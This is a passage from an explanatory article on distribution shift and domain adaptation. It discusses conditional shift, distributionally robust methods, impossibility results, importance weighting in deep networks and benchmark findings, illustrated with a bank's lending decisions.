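Liu and colleagues also looked at datasets often used to test models across demographic groups, including Adult and COMPAS. They trained a model on the largest group, then compared its performance on the smallest group with that of the best model for the smallest group. The gap was small. P(y|x) therefore seems to differ little between these groups, so good results on such datasets don't show that a method can handle a change in P(y|x).

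Conditional shift is less likely in images, which people label by looking at them. But a model can create this shift by discarding information. Domain-adversarial training (DANN) learns features that don't let a domain classifier tell source from target. Cai and colleagues examined it on satellite images, with training images from before 2013 and target images from 2016 onwards. DANN reduced the loss due to shifted features but increased the loss due to a changed relation between features and labels. Overall, it did no better than ordinary training.

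### Guarding against a change in P(y|x)

*Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) treats the two kinds of shift separately, as Ai and Ren did for prediction sets, and uses a worst case only for P(y|x). It applies this to choosing a decision policy, such as whom the bank should lend to. At every input, the adversary may pick any distribution of outcomes within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of δ from the original. The method looks for the policy with the highest average reward in this worst case.

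A radius of 0.05 nats lets a default rate rise from 5% to 13%, or from 20% to 34%. A ball of the same size around the joint distribution would be at least as cautious. Wang and colleagues proved that the learned policy's shortfall from the best robust policy shrinks as n^(−1/2), and that no method can improve on this rate. The proof assumes that the old policy gave every action a minimum probability at every input. A bank that automatically rejects some applicants doesn't meet this assumption.

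The radius also has to be large enough to include the actual shift. The collapse in tourism that raised hotel workers' default rate from 2% to 40% requires a radius of 0.9 nats. At that radius, the adversary can raise any 5% default rate to 52%, and the bank would probably stop lending.

Data from several sources can limit the adversary in a more informative way. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the target's inputs fixed and lets the adversary use any mixture of the sources' versions of P(y|x). Suppose hotel workers defaulted at rates of 2%, 10% and 20% in the bank's three regions. For hotel workers alone, the adversary can then choose any rate from 2% to 20%. The robust prediction is 20%, the most uncertain of these, and it guarantees a log loss of at most 0.72 bits. If 40% default,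 the actual loss is 1.1 bits, which is above the guarantee but only half the loss of the model that predicted 2%.

The guarantee requires the true P(y|x) to be one of these mixtures, with the same mixing weights at every input. A new region where hotel workers behave like those in the north and teachers like those in the south may fall outside the set of mixtures. In a simulation with two sources, Guo and colleagues' method had a lower worst-case loss than both ordinary training and standard group-based robust training, whatever the proportions of the two sources. But worst-case loss is the quantity that their method minimises.

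*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* adds a small Wasserstein ball around the target inputs for cases where they are few. It also extends the idea to a single source by treating random subsets of the data as separate sources. The paper reports consistent gains on handwritten digits and on images with misleading backgrounds, especially with few target images. However, random subsets differ only by chance and in their mix of subgroups. If no kind of hotel worker in the bank's records defaulted at a rate near 40%, splitting the records is unlikely to produce a source in which hotel workers default at that rate.

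### When source and target do not overlap

A model can fail in a new domain even when the covariate shift assumption holds exactly. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with points on a line. In the bank's case, suppose every past borrower had an odd income in dollars and repaid, while every applicant has an even income and will default. No income occurs in both groups, so they never have different default rates at the same income, and the assumption holds. The two groups also have nearly the same range and spread of incomes. But a model trained on the borrowers predicts that everyone will repay, and it is wrong about every applicant.

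Their proof that no algorithm can avoid this is short:

1. Take two possible worlds, one where all applicants default and one where all repay.
2. The past borrowers and the applicants' incomes are the same in both worlds, so any algorithm receives the same data.
3. A prediction that is wrong in one world is right in the other, so the algorithm's error rates in the two worlds add up to 1.
4. In at least one of the worlds, its error rate is therefore at least 50% with a probability of at least one half.

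Ben-David and colleagues show that the covariate shift assumption does not guarantee accurate predictions in a new domain, even if any two candidate classifiers disagree about equally often in both domains. The assumption is also insufficient if, instead, some simple classifier is accurate in both. Earlier work had shown that these two conditions together are sufficient without the covariate shift assumption.

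They also show that reweighting can either help or harm, even when the training data look the same. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with positive labels up to 0.7, negative labels from 0.7 to 0.9, and positive labels again above 0.9. The classifier must predict positive below some threshold and negative above it, and the best threshold for the source is 0.7. If all target inputs lie above 0.9, reweighting moves the threshold to 1, so the classifier predicts positive for every target input instead of negative. All its target predictions become right if the target labels are positive, and wrong if they are negative. The negative case is a conditional shift as described here, but interleaving source and target points, as with odd and even incomes, makes it consistent with covariate shift.

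Without overlap, the robust classifier can still guarantee a log loss of 1 bit in both worlds if it uses the exact density ratio, because r(x) is 0 for every applicant with an even income and the classifier predicts fifty-fifty. But a bank would have to estimate the ratio, and a domain classifier that varies smoothly with income can't distinguish odd incomes from even ones. It would put r(x) close to 1 everywhere, and the robust classifier would confidently predict repayment. So in practice the method also assumes that people whom the ratio estimate treats as similar have similar default rates.

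That assumption is always needed when inputs are detailed, because no two people have exactly the same file. Ben-David and colleagues point out that if no input occurs in both samples, any labels are consistent with covariate shift. According to *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), many modern problems with high-dimensional inputs have targets that the source doesn't cover.

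*PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) notes that adaptation should be achievable under covariate shift if source and target overlap enough that the ratio of source to target probability stays above some positive value. But it can still require a prohibitive amount of data. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) proved that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under strong assumptions about how source and target are related, and even if a small, known class contains a perfect classifier for the target. They also found settings where most of these examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are often much cheaper than labels.

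One could object that these are contrived worst cases. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, instead average over a known distribution of possible problems. The best learner then chooses the most probable label at each target input, given all the data. Let U be the average entropy of these label probabilities over the target, in bits, and e* the best learner's error rate. With two labels, they prove that the error rate of any learner is at least

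U²/4 + (e*)²

If the two worlds in the bank example are equally likely, U is 1 and e* is ½, so the bound is ½ and guessing can't be beaten even on average. The bound is much looser in milder cases. If the labels are completely uncertain for 20% of target inputs and known for the rest, the bound is 2%, although the best possible error rate is 10%. The bound also requires a probability distribution over problems, which a bank would have to make up.

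### Networks that fit every training example

Large neural networks can often classify every training example correctly, and when they do, reweighting the examples has little lasting effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018) found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that without regularisation, the impact of importance weights diminished as training went on.

Two data points are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose there is a negative example at x = −1 and a positive one at x = 1, and the positive one has an importance weight of 20. Logistic regression predicts log-odds of ax + b. Increasing a always reduces the loss, so a keeps growing during training. For a given large a, the best b is about ½ log 20, or 1.5, which puts the boundary between the classes at −1.5/a. The boundary is near −0.5 when a is 3 and near −0.005 when a is 300. With enough training, it approaches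 x = 0, where it would have been without any weights.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops a theory of this effect that also covers weights trained along with the model. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai and colleagues, 2022) studies weights that change during training, as they do in many robust methods. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training.) The paper proves that if the data are separable and each example's weight settles near a positive value, the training loss still falls to zero.

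Training against the worst group has the same difficulty. A network with almost no loss on every training example also has almost no loss on every group, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing one group over another. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that networks did poorly on new examples from some groups even though they fit those groups' training examples well.

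To remedy this, they kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, using either an unusually strong L2 penalty, which penalises large parameters, or early stopping. Combined with group-based robust training, this raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high. In the example with two points, a penalty that holds *a* at 3 would keep the boundary near −0.5. Early stopping works similarly, because *a* grows more slowly as the loss shrinks.

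Other kinds of regularisation are less reliable. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 penalties and batch normalisation restored some of the effect of importance weights, but dropout did not. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training and doesn't directly penalise large parameters. A small follow-up, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), got the same result for L2 and dropout on CIFAR-10 images. But when the shift was a class imbalance, the L2 penalty restored nothing, so the strength and type of regularisation probably need testing for each problem.

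### Why the robust classifier needs regularisation too

The density ratio doesn't protect the robust bias-aware classifier from this problem. Suppose there are two labels and some direction θ* in parameter space gives the correct label a higher score for every source example. Let mᵢ be the difference between the two scores for example i. The gradient from "Training against the worst-case labels" then has this slope along θ*:

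(1/n) Σᵢ mᵢ [1 − P̂(yᵢ|xᵢ)]

Every term is positive as long as θ is finite, so training never reaches a maximum and θ grows without limit. The log-odds are r(x) times the difference in θ·f between the labels, so they grow too, wherever r(x) is above 0 and the features favour one label. A small density ratio therefore delays overconfidence but doesn't prevent it. At a ratio of 0.01, a difference of 4 gives a probability of 51%, a difference of 400 gives 98%, and a difference of 4,000 gives practical certainty.

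The bank would have this problem if it used the default rate of its 100 low-income borrowers as a statistic and none of them had defaulted. An adversary that must match the rate exactly can't label any low-income applicant as a defaulter, so the classifier predicts repayment with certainty, even though these applicants have a density ratio of 0.05. But a true default rate of 3% would also produce no defaults among 100 borrowers about 5% of the time. If the adversary only has to match the rate within a margin that allows for this, it can choose 3%. The robust prediction is then a 3% chance of default, and the difference in θ·f stops growing at about 70.

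Liu and Ziebart's penalty ε‖θ‖ provides such a margin, so it is essential when the source data are separable. The penalty is harder to set for a neural network that learns its own features. The sampling error of an average is easy to calculate if the designer chose the statistic before seeing the labels. But a network learns features that separate its training labels, so their averages in the training sample will tend to look more informative than they are. The class regularisation in the deep version of the classifier doesn't solve this, because it divides the true label's score by a constant and the score can still grow without limit. An additional penalty or early stopping is needed to limit the score.

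### What benchmarks find

Large comparisons have mostly found little benefit from training methods designed for shift. WILDS is a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, such as those between hospitals or between years of satellite images. Cai and colleagues cite an evaluation on WILDS by Shiori Sagawa and others, in which models trained with ordinary methods did much worse on the target than on the source, and specialised methods gave no meaningful improvement. DomainBed, which Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz released in 2020, tests image classifiers on a domain not seen in training. Carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well on it as the specialised methods.

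Results on tabular data are similar. *Wild-Tab* (2023) compared ten methods for predicting quantities under shift, and ordinary training rivalled the best of them. In Liu and colleagues' tests, no method was consistently best across shifts. Ensembles of decision trees were competitive but still lost a lot of accuracy on the target. The performance of distributionally robust methods varied greatly with their settings, which is a serious drawback when there are no target labels to tune them on.

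These findings are unsurprising. In many of the tabular shifts, P(y|x) changed, so ambiguity sets built for covariate shift would not include them. Large image networks can fit their training data, which weakens robust losses, and joint worst-case training can favour the same classifier as ordinary training. But even in the constructed shift from younger to older people, where P(y|x) stayed the same, accuracy fell by 11.2 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that existing robust methods still have difficulty with covariate shift.

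The benchmarks test the robust bias-aware classifier less directly, because they mainly compare accuracy or average error, whereas its main benefit in earlier experiments was in its predicted probabilities. Reporting high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs does not improve a model's accuracy. Benchmarks that scored log loss on the target domain would be a fairer test, and would also show when the classifier is too cautious.

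Large pretrained models have given designers a different starting point, but the 2025 and 2026 calibration tests described earlier showed that they have not removed the problem. For tabular data, *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) tested features from language models on 7,650 shifts between places in US census data. As its title indicates, these features made models easier to adapt to a change in P(y|x). Its premise is that source data may provide little information about the target when P(y|x) changes.

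This kind of adaptation needs some target labels, and so does checking whether P(y|x) has changed. Liu and colleagues found that even a small labelled validation set from the target helped greatly, and argue that designers should think more about collecting better data. They trained one model on incomes in California and another on incomes in Puerto Rico. The two models disagreed most about college graduates in jobs such as management, business and education. A bank could make the same comparison with its first few hundred new loans, then collect more records, or more information per applicant, where the old and new default patterns differ most.
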